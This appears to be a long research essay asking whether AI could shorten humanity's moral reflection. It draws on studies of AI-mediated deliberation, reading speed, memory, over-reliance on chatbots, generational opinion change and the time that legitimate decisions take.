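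Ord replied that he agreed with so much of the post that he saw the Long Self-Correction and the Long Reflection as parts of the same thing, and would endorse both. Dai's list is about improving people's abilities, and Ord thinks a reflection would have to do that along the way, as well as gather scientific knowledge about what is achievable and what it would require. He wasn't completely convinced by the post, though, and said he wasn't even sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement.

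They also disagree about the order of events. Ord wants humanity to become safe first and then reflect. Dai doubts that humanity can be safe until it has mostly corrected these flaws, because they might lead people to get stuck with bad values or end reflection early out of overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to move slowly enough for people to learn about and avoid them.

That is reasonable for a reflection lasting thousands of years, but much less so for a fast one. If AI packed a thousand years of moral change into three, a trap that would have taken a century to become inescapable would do so in about four months. People would have to notice it within those months while still thinking at their usual speed.

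Both men are hopeful because a messy mixture of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society has improved people's morals before. Dai calls this progress mysterious, and if nobody knows what caused it, we can't be sure that AI would supply more of the cause.

### Trying things out

Moral deliberation may be hard to speed up partly because it depends on experience. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* describes a high-school student who believes she values being a doctor because her parents say they would be proud. She trains for ten years and finds out in her first month at work that she hates it. People's moral opinions about unfamiliar situations may be just as unreliable, because people extrapolate from the few situations they have lived through. The commenter proposes that society take a small step, see what happens and then deliberate about the next one.

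A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* likewise argues that people have to test moral reasoning in the world before its mistakes accumulate, and concludes that reflection should go on alongside expansion into space without delaying it much. But settling other star systems is a bad way to test moral reasoning, because people might not be able to reverse a result they didn't like.

Some experiments can be quick. The student could have learned a lot from a week on a hospital ward. AI could help people design short trials like that, and it could get more out of the experience humanity already has, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to do with existing scientific data. This would speed up some of the learning, but it wouldn't help much with questions like what it is like to grow old under a new form of government.

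### Ethics without an answer key

Even if more good thinking would help, AI would still have to be capable of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest acceleration in subjects where pure reasoning gets results, such as mathematics. Moral philosophy also relies heavily on reasoning, but its conclusions are much harder to check because no program verifies them. In mathematics, a computer can verify a proof written in a suitable form, so an AI can make a million attempts and learn from the ones that pass.

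Science tests often handle a similar difficulty by relying on experts. GPQA, a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions written by experts, confirmed its answers by checking that other experts agreed. GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on it, and 18 months later the best models outperformed people with PhD-level training. The same method would work for moral questions with uncontroversial answers. But experts disagree on the questions that people want a long reflection for, and an AI with better answers than theirs would get low marks. For example, a panel of philosophers in Aristotle's Athens might well have failed an AI for opposing slavery.

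*DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how opinions change when people talk to AI models with how they change in human deliberation, which it uses as the standard. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public receives balanced briefing materials and discusses them, and researchers record how opinions change. For the benchmark, people sent two to ten messages to a randomly chosen AI model about proposals from earlier polls, and researchers compared their changes in opinion with those in the polls. The study included a control condition because half of the twelve topics were about how people and chatbots interact, and merely talking to a chatbot might change someone's mind about those.

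This is a sensible way to look for slanted advice. If short chats moved opinions in the same direction as the polls had, AI might also provide some of the benefits of a deliberative poll in much less time. But the benchmark can't show that an AI has better moral judgment than the public, because such an AI would sometimes lead people to conclusions that the polls didn't reach, and would score worse for it.

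The problem may be more fundamental than a lack of good tests. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* argued that even the best process of reflection people can think of may miss crucial information or fail to keep out harmful influences. The commenter imagined someone who spends a hundred years trying to factorize an enormous number by the best method they know, and finds only 2 and 7. A stranger then tells them another factor, but afterwards hypnotizes them into believing that the answer is 2 × 2.

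Another commenter replied that the number has the same factors whatever anyone does, whereas on some views of ethics the right values are the ones that a good process of reflection produces. If those views are correct, AI can't discover the answer independently of such a process, though it can help the process go well. On either view, AI can point out contradictions, missing facts and neglected arguments, which people can often check themselves. This is useful, and AI can already do some of it quickly, but it is far from settling the disputed questions.

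### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help people deliberate together. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its system for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors, patients and advocates took part in repeated consultations, and many of them praised the resulting formula, but the process took 20 years.

The best-known attempt to make group deliberation faster is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Participants usually worked in groups of five and considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without ever talking to one another directly.

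First, each person spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings like votes in an election and shows the members the top statements. The members rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system then drafts revised statements for them to rank.

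Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and were promised a generous bonus, but they weren't professionals. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first versions about two-thirds of the time.

Their own opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other. It rose by about eight points on average, which is equivalent to about one person in 25 moving from the minority to the majority. That change is modest, but a comparison group of 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions showed no change.

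It is less clear that the AI caused the convergence. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so having a mediator may matter more than whether the mediator is a machine.

### What became faster

The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes. But a full round still took about 15 minutes, because people had to write, read and rank. If a human mediator needed five minutes for each of two statements, the round would take 25 minutes, so the machine would save 40% of the time. By Amdahl's law, an even faster machine would save almost no more, because participants would still need the same 15 minutes. Low and colleagues likewise criticize AI mediation in general for speeding up the mediator without reducing the work for participants.

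The possible gains are larger when more people take part. Opinions in the experiments averaged 65 words, so a person reading at an ordinary pace would need more than four hours to read a thousand of them. A modern language model can take in that much text at once. However, the researchers tested only small groups. Even a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the British population used the same small-group procedure, so it didn't show that one statement could satisfy hundreds of people.

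In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that statements for much larger groups might be short and bland. It would also be hard to tell whether a summary of a thousand opinions included some that the AI had made up. They suggest dividing a thousand people into a hundred tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at each level.

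With groups of ten, ten levels would be enough to include everyone alive. If each level took 15 minutes, humanity could have a common statement in two and a half hours. This estimate ignores translation, internet access and who would rank the statements at the higher levels, but it suggests that combining opinions needn't take long even on a huge scale. The greater worry is that after ten rounds of looking for common ground, the final statement might have little content left.

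Including more people also depends on whether they want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites evidence that some groups are much less willing to accept AI mediation. If those people stay away, the process may represent the population less well even if it reaches more people.

### Whether the discussions were better

Later experiments tested AI in live discussions. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) assigned 1,475 people in 281 groups to choose the best city for a sporting event. The information was spread among the members, so they had to pool it to find the right answer. Some groups had GPT-4o as a facilitator, and others had a human facilitator, a single message encouraging them to share information, or no help. The AI got people to share more, mainly by drawing in the least active members. But neither human nor AI facilitation significantly affected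 the final decision.

The experiment's task had a correct answer, so it could test whether better discussion led to better decisions. It showed that a group can share more information without making a better choice. However, choosing a city isn't a moral question, and the result might be different with a stronger AI or more time.

AI can also raise arguments that nobody in a discussion has raised. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two trials of a bot that did this in ten-minute discussions about using AI in healthcare. The bot widened the range of arguments even when participants knew it was an AI. For moral deliberation, a wider range of arguments may be more valuable than agreement, because people can't weigh an argument they haven't heard.

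How people feel about AI help is a poor guide to how well it works. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people in groups of three decided how to divide real money among charities. They preferred discussions with an AI facilitator, mostly because these seemed more inclusive, but the facilitator didn't significantly increase consensus or make participation more equal. The Habermas Machine has somewhat better support, because outside raters also found its statements clearer and more informative than the human-written ones, though clear, informative statements can still be morally wrong.

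The system's designers trained it to win endorsement, and the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues acknowledges that they deliberately set aside whether participants' initial opinions were well informed. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. The original paper replies that people can endorse a statement because it fairly describes their disagreement. That is a fair reply, but it leaves open whether anybody's moral views improved. For example, free citizens in ancient Athens might have endorsed a balanced statement about slavery, especially if no slaves took part in the discussion.

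The citizens' assembly shows how hard it is to tell whether a change in opinion is moral progress. Over three weekly sessions, support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country. Opinions on Brexit didn't move. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. People would disagree about whether these changes were moral progress or mistakes, and the assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding that might have helped settle the question.

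The results also don't show whether the new opinions lasted, because the surveys came immediately before and after the discussions. Before anyone made an irreversible choice based on such opinions, it would be worth knowing whether people still held them after living with them for a while and hearing the best objections. Researchers could survey the same people again a year later, but AI couldn't shorten that wait.

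## The limits of human attention, memory and experience

However quickly AI can write moral arguments, people who want to reach their own conclusions still have to read them. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most fall between 175 and 300. Someone who read for 2,000 hours a year, roughly the hours of a full-time job, would get through

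2,000 hours × 60 minutes × 238 words ≈ 28.6 million words

That is about 5,700 essays of 5,000 words each. If a thousand AIs each wrote one such essay a day, the reader would see less than 2% of them, and adding more AIs would lower the percentage. A person with one free hour a week could read about 150 essays a year. Both totals leave no time to stop and think.

Speed reading doesn't help much. Brysbaert quotes a rough calculation that the eye makes about four stops a second and takes in seven or eight letters clearly at each, which works out at 280 words a minute. Researchers can remove the need for eye movements by flashing words one at a time at the same spot, but the fastest confirmed speed with comprehension is still about 800 words a minute, according to Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?*. That would raise the yearly total to 96 million words, 3.4 times as many.

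Careful reading is slower. Brysbaert cites older estimates by the reading researcher Ronald Carver of 200 words a minute for learning a text well enough to pass a multiple-choice test and 138 for memorizing it. Brysbaert doubts that readers switch between fixed speeds like these, but people probably can't judge a difficult moral argument as fast as they read a magazine. At 138 words a minute, the yearly total falls to under 17 million words.

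### Ten bits a second

Some researchers measure these limits in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), Coupé, Oh and colleagues found that people speak at about 39 bits a second in languages as different as Basque and Vietnamese. They recorded 170 people reading 15 short texts aloud in 17 languages, and multiplied syllables per second by the average information in a syllable, which is higher when the syllable is harder to predict from the one before. A syllable carries 8 bits on average in Vietnamese and 4.8 in Basque, but people speak more slowly in languages with more information per syllable. Coupé and colleagues suggest that much faster rates would be too demanding for speakers and listeners, though they measured only speaking.

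Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give a lower figure of about 10 bits a second for human behaviour in general. Their examples include an expert typist who copies two words a second, which is 10 bits a second at five characters a word and one bit a character. Another is a champion who memorized a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at nearly 12 bits a second.

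The two estimates differ partly because the figure of one bit a character excludes everything a reader can guess from the preceding text, while Coupé and colleagues excluded only what can be guessed from the previous syllable in the same word. Reading at 238 words a minute comes to about 20 bits a second by the typist's formula. Zheng and Meister's table lists 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech, so "ten" is only a rough order of magnitude.

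Researchers also dispute what the number leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that it ignores the unconscious control of movements such as walking, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the number measures how quickly people settle which of a task's possible outcomes will happen. A faster inner stream of plans or meanings might lie behind this, but its speed is an open question.

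For moral deliberation, a bigger problem is that bits measure how unpredictable a message is, not how much it matters. By the typist's formula, "Your brother would have done the same for you" contains about 45 bits, the same as a record of 45 coin tosses. The sentence could change someone's mind because speaker and listener already share so much background, as Jiang points out about language generally. Dividing the length of an argument by 10 bits a second therefore doesn't tell us how long a person needs to judge it.

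Zheng and Meister's evidence that conscious thought is serial is more useful here. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. A person has to think about the AIs' objections one after another, however many they raise.

### Memory and time away from a problem

People also forget most of what they read once. The brain keeps stabilizing new memories for hours after learning, partly during sleep, and people remember more when they spread their study over time. In an experiment published in 2008, the psychologist Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues taught facts to more than 1,350 people, had them review the facts after gaps of up to three and a half months, and tested them up to a year later. The best gap was longer when the test was later. For a test a year later, it was about two and a half to five weeks, or 5 to 10% of the year.

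Suppose a moral education had twenty stages, each of which relied on a firm memory of the one before, and students needed three weeks between first learning a stage and reviewing it. The gaps would add up to 14 months. Students could learn other subjects in the meantime, but extra AI tutors couldn't remove the gaps without some loss of memory. Notes would only partly help, because a person can look up an argument they know they need, but they usually have to remember last spring's argument to notice that today's contradicts it.

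Time away from a problem can help too, an effect psychologists call incubation. Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod reviewed 117 studies in 2009 and found that people who took a break from a problem were, on average, somewhat better at solving it. Most of the experiments used short breaks and puzzles with known answers, so they are weak evidence that people need months to think over a moral question. If a short break provides most of the benefit, incubation will hardly delay moral deliberation. A slow change of heart about how to treat one's parents or what to do with one's life may be a different process that is much harder to study in a laboratory.

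### Experiences that nobody can judge in advance

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't evaluate some choices properly until they have made them. She imagines having the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say they love their new lives but can't explain to a human what it is like. You don't know what you would be choosing, and their enthusiasm might only show that becoming a vampire makes people enjoy being one. Paul thinks having a first child can be like this. It teaches parents something they couldn't have learned from books, and it may also change what they care about, so that they judge the outcome by different values from the ones they had when they chose.

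This could matter a great deal for decisions about the far future. If people were deciding whether to give their descendants new emotions or much longer lives, AI could tell them how volunteers had fared and what they now thought. According to Paul's argument, people would still lack part of what they needed to know. Someone would have to live that way for a time, and no one could quickly learn what the two-hundredth year of a life is like.

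The argument doesn't apply to every moral question. People don't need to have been enslaved to know that slavery is wrong, and testimony from people who were enslaved helped convince others. Paul's challenge is strongest when an experience changes the standard people use to judge it.

An AI adviser would have to decide how to treat such changes. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers advisers that help people live up to the values they aspire to. Such an adviser could block real growth by holding users to the values they started with, or help them abandon a good resolution in a moment of weakness by following whatever they want now. Lang proposes that the adviser reason with the user about which kind of change has occurred, and question a radical change of course unless there is an equally radical reason for it, such as a transformative experience. This seems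 a sensible way to keep people in charge of their values, but it takes more of their time than advice they can simply follow.

### Ten minutes at the door

Some experiences that change moral attitudes are very short. In 2016 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported a field experiment with 501 voters in Miami. Canvassers talked to some of the voters for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people, and asked them to remember a time when others had judged them for being different. The canvassers talked to the rest about recycling. The first group became about ten points warmer towards transgender people on a 100-point scale, relative to the second, and the effect was still there three months later.

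Kalla and Broockman published three more experiments in 2020, with 6,869 voters in total. In one, canvassers talked with voters about unauthorized immigrants. Arguments alone didn't change voters' attitudes, but when canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters without judging them, attitudes became more favourable and stayed that way for at least four months. The effect was 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd.

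These results are awkward for the idea that moral progress is waiting for more arguments. They don't refute it, because voters had probably heard the usual arguments about immigration before, and a really new one might have worked better. The experiments also measured attitudes, and lasting change can be a lasting mistake. Still, they suggest that a person's own memories can do something that a stack of essays can't, and that it needn't take long. The slow part was finding out whether the effect lasted. (Changing the attitudes of a whole population is a much larger job.)

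### Ways round the limits

The most obvious remedy is for AI to read everything and pass on only the best. Choosing ten arguments out of a thousand would save a reader 99% of the work, but it would also give whoever chose them a lot of influence. The reader could check some of the rejected arguments at random. If 5% of the rejects were important, a sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including one. If only one in a thousand was important, the chance would be about 5%. Spot checks would therefore usually reveal a badly biased selection but could easily miss a single decisive argument. Asking several independently built AIs to argue for the rejected material might help find it.

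Summaries work best when readers already know the subject. One line may remind a philosopher of a famous objection that a newcomer would need several pages to understand. But the most valuable product of AI-accelerated deliberation would be moral ideas that are new to everyone, and those are the hardest to summarize.

People can also divide the reading. A thousand full-time readers could cover 28.6 billion words a year, and if each wrote a 500-word report, anyone could read them all in about 35 hours. This saves a lot of time, and science already works more or less this way. But the final reader has to trust a thousand others, and some judgments are hard to split up. One person can check the biology in an argument about animal pain while another checks the logic, but somebody still has to decide how much animal pain matters compared with everything else.

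A more radical approach is to change the brain. Elon Musk founded the brain-implant company Neuralink partly because he thinks human communication is too slow for people to keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that an implant would let Musk communicate at about 10 bits a second, no faster than he could by telephone. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering might never overcome the speed limit on conscious thought.

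Jiang is more hopeful about modest gains, especially for people with damaged nerves or muscles, but expects diminishing returns. An implant might detect a word or a preference before the person has decided to express it, but the person would still have to confirm it before it counted as something they had said. The same is surely true of moral conclusions, since detecting the beginnings of a new belief in someone's brain wouldn't show that they accept it.

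An emulation, a working computer copy of a particular person's brain, could avoid the limit altogether. At a hundred times human speed, it could do a year's reading in under four days. It could also gain experience quickly if it had a simulated world and other fast minds to live with. But after one calendar year the copy would have lived for a century, and it might have little in common with the original person. If that person adopted its conclusions, this would be delegated reflection, in which AIs or simulated people reflect on behalf of real ones. If everybody became an emulation, humanity itself would be thinking faster, but people would first have to accept a very large change in what they are. Paul thinks nobody can evaluate that kind of choice beforehand.

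### Reaching a conclusion without understanding it

Selection and summary save time only if people still do the judging. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer uncritically instead of reasoning for oneself. They gave people puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong, and let some of them consult a chatbot secretly set to give either correct answers or confident wrong ones. According to *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account from Wharton, the business school where they work, people who consulted the chatbot scored 25 percentage points above the unaided group when it was right and 15 points below when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time.

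If those two effects stayed the same, an AI would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 38% of the time. Deferring to a good AI may therefore be rational. But people who defer haven't checked anything, so their agreement adds little evidence that the AI is right.

Relying on AI can also leave people less able to work without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants GPT-5 while they practised fractions, then took it away without warning for three test problems. In the first experiment, these participants solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 74% for people who had practised alone. However, the researchers had excluded people who did badly in practice, which probably removed more weak participants from the unaided group. A second experiment, which analysed 585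 people, fixed this by testing everyone's ability beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the test problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the unaided group. People chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them might explain some of the gap. Liu and colleagues also report worse unaided performance in reading comprehension, which is closer to following an argument than solving the test problems is.

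Fractions and puzzles test skill more than understanding. *Studies Find LLM Reliance Can Make You Dumber* (Denis, 2026), a magazine column, describes a study that comes closer to testing understanding. About 4,500 people researched topics with either a chatbot or Google, and the chatbot users gained shallower knowledge. For instance, after researching how to start a vegetable garden, they gave worse advice about it.

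Better design can reduce or even reverse the damage. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which students learned more with a structured AI tutor, and concludes that research hasn't yet established whether AI generally helps or harms understanding. That seems right. None of these experiments asked people to work out a moral view over months, and an AI that questions its users might well help them understand more than they would alone.

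Shaw and Nave found that people were much more likely to override the chatbot's mistakes when they earned rewards for accuracy and learned at once whether each answer was right. Nobody can supply that feedback on disputed moral questions. Instead, we could ask people to explain the argument for a conclusion and the best objection to it, without help, before they adopt it. That might take an hour for each conclusion, and an AI couldn't do it for them.

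## Moral change that waits for new generations

People can understand an argument and still not change their minds. If enough people keep their old moral views, a new one may not become widely accepted until a new generation grows up, and AI can do little to speed that up.

A cohort is a group of people born at about the same time. Public opinion can shift through cohort replacement, as older people die and young people with different views take their place, or through change within cohorts, as living people change their minds. Better and faster arguments could speed up only the change within cohorts.

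Pollsters who repeat a question every year usually ask different people each time. Researchers can still follow a cohort, for example by comparing what people born in the 1940s said in 1990 with what a new sample of them said in 2010. *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* splits the total shift in opinion into a part due to the changing mix of cohorts, a part due to changing opinions within them, and an interaction between the two. The split doesn't show whether a cohort's opinions changed because its members got older or because of events in those years. It also misses changes of opinion that cancel out within a cohort.

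A panel survey interviews the same people more than once, so it can show who changed their minds. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same Sex Marriage* (2019) argues that researchers need such data to learn what changes people's minds, because the fact that young people are more accepting of same-sex marriage explains little about why older people came to accept it.

### How seldom adults change settled views

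*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) is one large test of this kind. It used data from the long-running US General Social Survey, which interviewed each panel of people three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. The 183 items covered attitudes and habits, from views on abortion to churchgoing.

Three interviews are better than two because a new answer may be only a passing mood or a slip. If people really change their minds, their second answer should predict the third better than the first does. If they have a settled view and wobble around it, both earlier answers should be equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey fitted this equation, where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's three answers:

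E(y₃) = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

Here α is a constant and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one. A φ of 0.5 means settled views, and a φ closer to 1 means more lasting change. For most items, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If their answers were only fluctuating, about 129 of them should have repeated the new answer at the third interview. 147 did, so only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have made a lasting change. On most items, less than 1% of people made a lasting change in two years, and on the rest, no more than 5% did.

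These figures may be a little low, because random errors in the answers pull φ towards 0.5 and α would absorb any shift that moved everyone equally. Even if people had only a 1% chance of a lasting change every two years, 18% would change at least once in forty years, though not all in the same direction. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer panels that people's attitudes change after major transitions in their lives. Adults can therefore change settled views, but they seldom do so quickly.

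### Planck's remark about funerals

The physicist Max Planck remarked that even in science, a new truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) note in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that earlier studies gave little support to the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than novices. Their own study tested whether eminent scientists hold back progress of a more ordinary kind.

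"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" studied 452 leading life scientists who died while still doing research, at a median age of 61. It compared 3,076 small subfields where they had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading figures were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The number of outsiders' papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%.

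The newcomers mostly came from other fields and weren't necessarily young. Very few of the dead scientists had controlled funding or journals, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous figure. The newcomers didn't publish more in total, because they gave up work elsewhere.

This supports only part of Planck's remark. A leader's departure did let new ideas in, but experienced people contributed many of them, without waiting for a new generation to grow up. If moral thinking works similarly, people could avoid some of the delay by making the most influential participants in a deliberation step down after a few years. The study measured publications and citations, though, and a much-cited moral idea can be wrong.

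### How long replacement takes

Suppose that 2% of adults die each year and the same number of young people take their place. A moral view has the support of 20% of the original population and 80% of the newcomers, and nobody ever changes their mind. After t years, its share of support is

80% − 60% × 0.98ᵗ

Support reaches half after about 35 years and two-thirds after about 75. The formula assumes that newcomers are as likely to die as anyone else. If only members of the original population died, support would reach a majority after 25 years.

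If just 1% of the people who rejected the view adopted it each year, and nobody abandoned it, the wait for a majority would fall from 35 years to about 20. But Kiley and Vaisey found much lower rates of lasting change on most questions, and those changes could go in either direction.

### Same-sex marriage

American opinion on same-sex marriage changed faster than this. Gallup (2026) reports the percentage of adults who think the law should recognize such marriages, though the wording of the question changed slightly after the earliest polls.

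| Poll | Support |
|---|---|
| March 1996 | 27% |
| May 2004 | 42% |
| May 2011 | 53% |
| May 2015 | 60% |
| May 2022 | 71% |
| May 2023 | 71% |
| May 2024 | 69% |
| May 2025 | 68% |
| May 2026 | 65% |

Support for same-sex marriage took 15 years to rise from 27% to its first majority. Generational replacement helped, but most of the change happened within cohorts. According to Big Think, a paper in *Social Science Quarterly* attributed only a third of the change between 1988 and 2006 to replacement. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020), which used answers from 13,483 adults in 1988 and from 2004 to 2018, also found that the main cause was a shift among people of all ages. The Economist's *Talkin’ ’bout my generation* reports that support among people born between 1928 and 1945 rose from 20% in 2004 to 49%.

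The Economist calls gay marriage an exception among political issues, and Kiley and Vaisey's results are consistent with this. All six of their questions about gay rights showed lasting change. Opinion on legalizing marijuana had also shifted a lot in recent years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that shift mainly to generational replacement.

Living people can change their minds back, too. The six-point fall in support for same-sex marriage since 2023 is only just outside the margin of error for comparing two polls of this size, but support has dropped in three polls in a row. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that most of the fall was among Republicans, whose support fell from 55% in 2022 to 37%. Some of that may be due to people joining or leaving the party. Generational replacement can hardly explain the overall fall, since 78% of adults under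 35 support same-sex marriage, compared with 52% of those aged 55 and over.

### The slave trade and slavery in Britain

British campaigners founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade in 1787. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833. The act took effect in most of the empire in 1834, but most of the people it freed had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. Thomas Clarkson, one of the society's founders, was 27 when it started and lived to see the apprenticeships end.

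There were no opinion polls to show how much of the change was due to generational replacement. If 2% of adults died each year, a third of the adults alive in 1787 would have died by 1807 and about 60% by 1833, and the real turnover was probably faster because people died younger then. The 1807 ban on the slave trade is therefore the better example of change within a lifetime. However, these dates only show when Parliament acted. Few people could vote then, so public opinion may have changed earlier.

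Both cases also look slower when measured from the first advocates. Quakers condemned the slave trade for decades before 1787, and American same-sex couples were already suing for the right to marry in the early 1970s. Most people ignored or rejected the argument for a long time before the quick change came.

### What changed living minds

Kiley and Vaisey argue that attitudes toward gay rights changed because the issue got enormous public attention while political leaders, including Barack Obama, were changing their positions. Many people also found out that a friend or relative was gay, which probably helped. The British abolitionists had petitions, a diagram of captives packed into the slave ship *Brookes*, and the autobiography of Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved.

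AI could supply some of this. It could find and translate testimony from people whom the public rarely hears, and help small groups organize a campaign. It could also advise political leaders, a group small enough to change its mind quickly. But if the public merely followed its leaders, it wouldn't have reflected much itself. AI also can't give someone a brother who comes out, and I suspect meeting a convincing chatbot would be a poor substitute.

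Attention is even harder to supply. Kiley and Vaisey point out that only a few issues can be prominent at once, so only a few views can change this fast in any period. Suppose a society can hold five major moral debates at a time and each takes 15 years, as the one over same-sex marriage did. Fifty debates would take 150 years, even if AI had prepared the best arguments for all of them on the first day. Trying to settle many questions at once would make this worse, because each question would get less attention.

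### Whether the delay is a defect

The delay harms people who suffer under a mistaken moral view. People who were enslaved in the British Caribbean in 1787 needed the law to change in their lifetimes, and many died before it did. Generational replacement does at least remove errors that no argument can correct, because the people who built their lives or fortunes on them eventually die.

But replacement removes good views as easily as bad ones. In the example above, 20% of the old and 80% of the young hold a view. If those percentages were reversed, a hard-won view would lose its majority after the same 35 years, without anybody hearing a good argument against it. This could happen when the old learned something by living through a war or dictatorship that the young know only from school. New generations also don't always move in the same direction. *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate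 Atop the Liberal Plateau*, an analysis of American surveys from the 1970s and 1980s, found that people born after the Second World War were not consistently more liberal than their elders.

Settled views change slowly, which therefore gives some protection against a passing panic or a skilful campaign, though the recent polls suggest that this protection is imperfect. Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who find it morally acceptable to have a baby outside marriage fell from 70% to 58% in four years. Whether that is a loss or a correction is a moral question that can't be settled by polling. A slow process at least leaves people time to argue about it before anyone does something irreversible.

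Longer lives would change this balance. If people lived ten times as long and only 0.2% of adults died each year, the majority in the example would take about 350 years instead of 35. Famous figures could also discourage challengers for centuries. Opinion would still change somewhat, since Danigelis (2007) found significant attitude changes within cohorts of Americans aged 60 and over in surveys from 1972 to 2004, but nobody knows whether people would be as open to change at 300. A civilization that greatly extended lives before a Long Reflection would have more time to think but would have to rely much more on people changing their own minds.

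### A reflection that lasts only years

A short reflection would depend on the same thing. If newcomers replaced 2% of adults each year, they would make up about 6% of adults after three years. People whose views had already formed would therefore do almost all of the reflecting, however much AI helped them. If nobody changed their mind, support for the view in the example would rise from 20% to less than 24% in those three years, and to only 31% after ten.

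People might still change their minds on a few questions that got intense attention, as Americans did about same-sex marriage. On the rest, AI might mostly help them make their existing opinions more consistent, which is useful but won't remove an error that nearly everyone shares. Kiley and Vaisey found that lasting change was least common in views on gender, family, race and institutions, and inferred that most people settle these views by age 18. About 30% of the world's people are younger than that. If a three-year reflection ended in an irreversible choice, these young people would live with it longest, and most of them would still be too young to vote on it.

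## How long legitimate collective decisions take

After a population changes its mind, it still has to turn its new opinion into a decision. If an AI then acts on that decision everywhere, the result will affect people who voted against it, people who took no part and children too young to vote. A decision is legitimate if the people bound by it have a reason to accept it even when they disagree. Faster thinking may not shorten the time it takes to earn that legitimacy.

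The argument for a minimum time has four steps:

1. Values that an AI will impose on everyone need legitimacy.
2. Legitimacy requires notice, a real chance to object, a decision by an accountable body, and a chance to revise the decision later.
3. Each of these takes calendar time, however fast anyone thinks.
4. So no legitimate route can be quicker than the four periods added together.

Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, defends something close to the second step. He would let language models suggest options, but identifiable people would have to supply the moral premises. A committee working without AI would then accept, amend or reject each proposal and record its reasons and any dissent. Whoever adopted a proposal would have to monitor its results, and revise or revoke it if those results didn't match the expectations that had justified it.

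Rivelli's main reason for having people approve every result is that a machine can't get a moral standard from data alone, since it would already need a standard to choose among the moral theories in that data. This shows that people have to make a moral choice somewhere, but not that they have to approve every result, because the people who chose CEV's procedure would also have made a moral choice. A better reason for approving results is that the procedure, or the program implementing it, might contain a mistake. Rivelli also wants AI in ethical deliberation because institutions are too slow for current technology, yet his committee is a serial step that AI isn't allowed to shorten.

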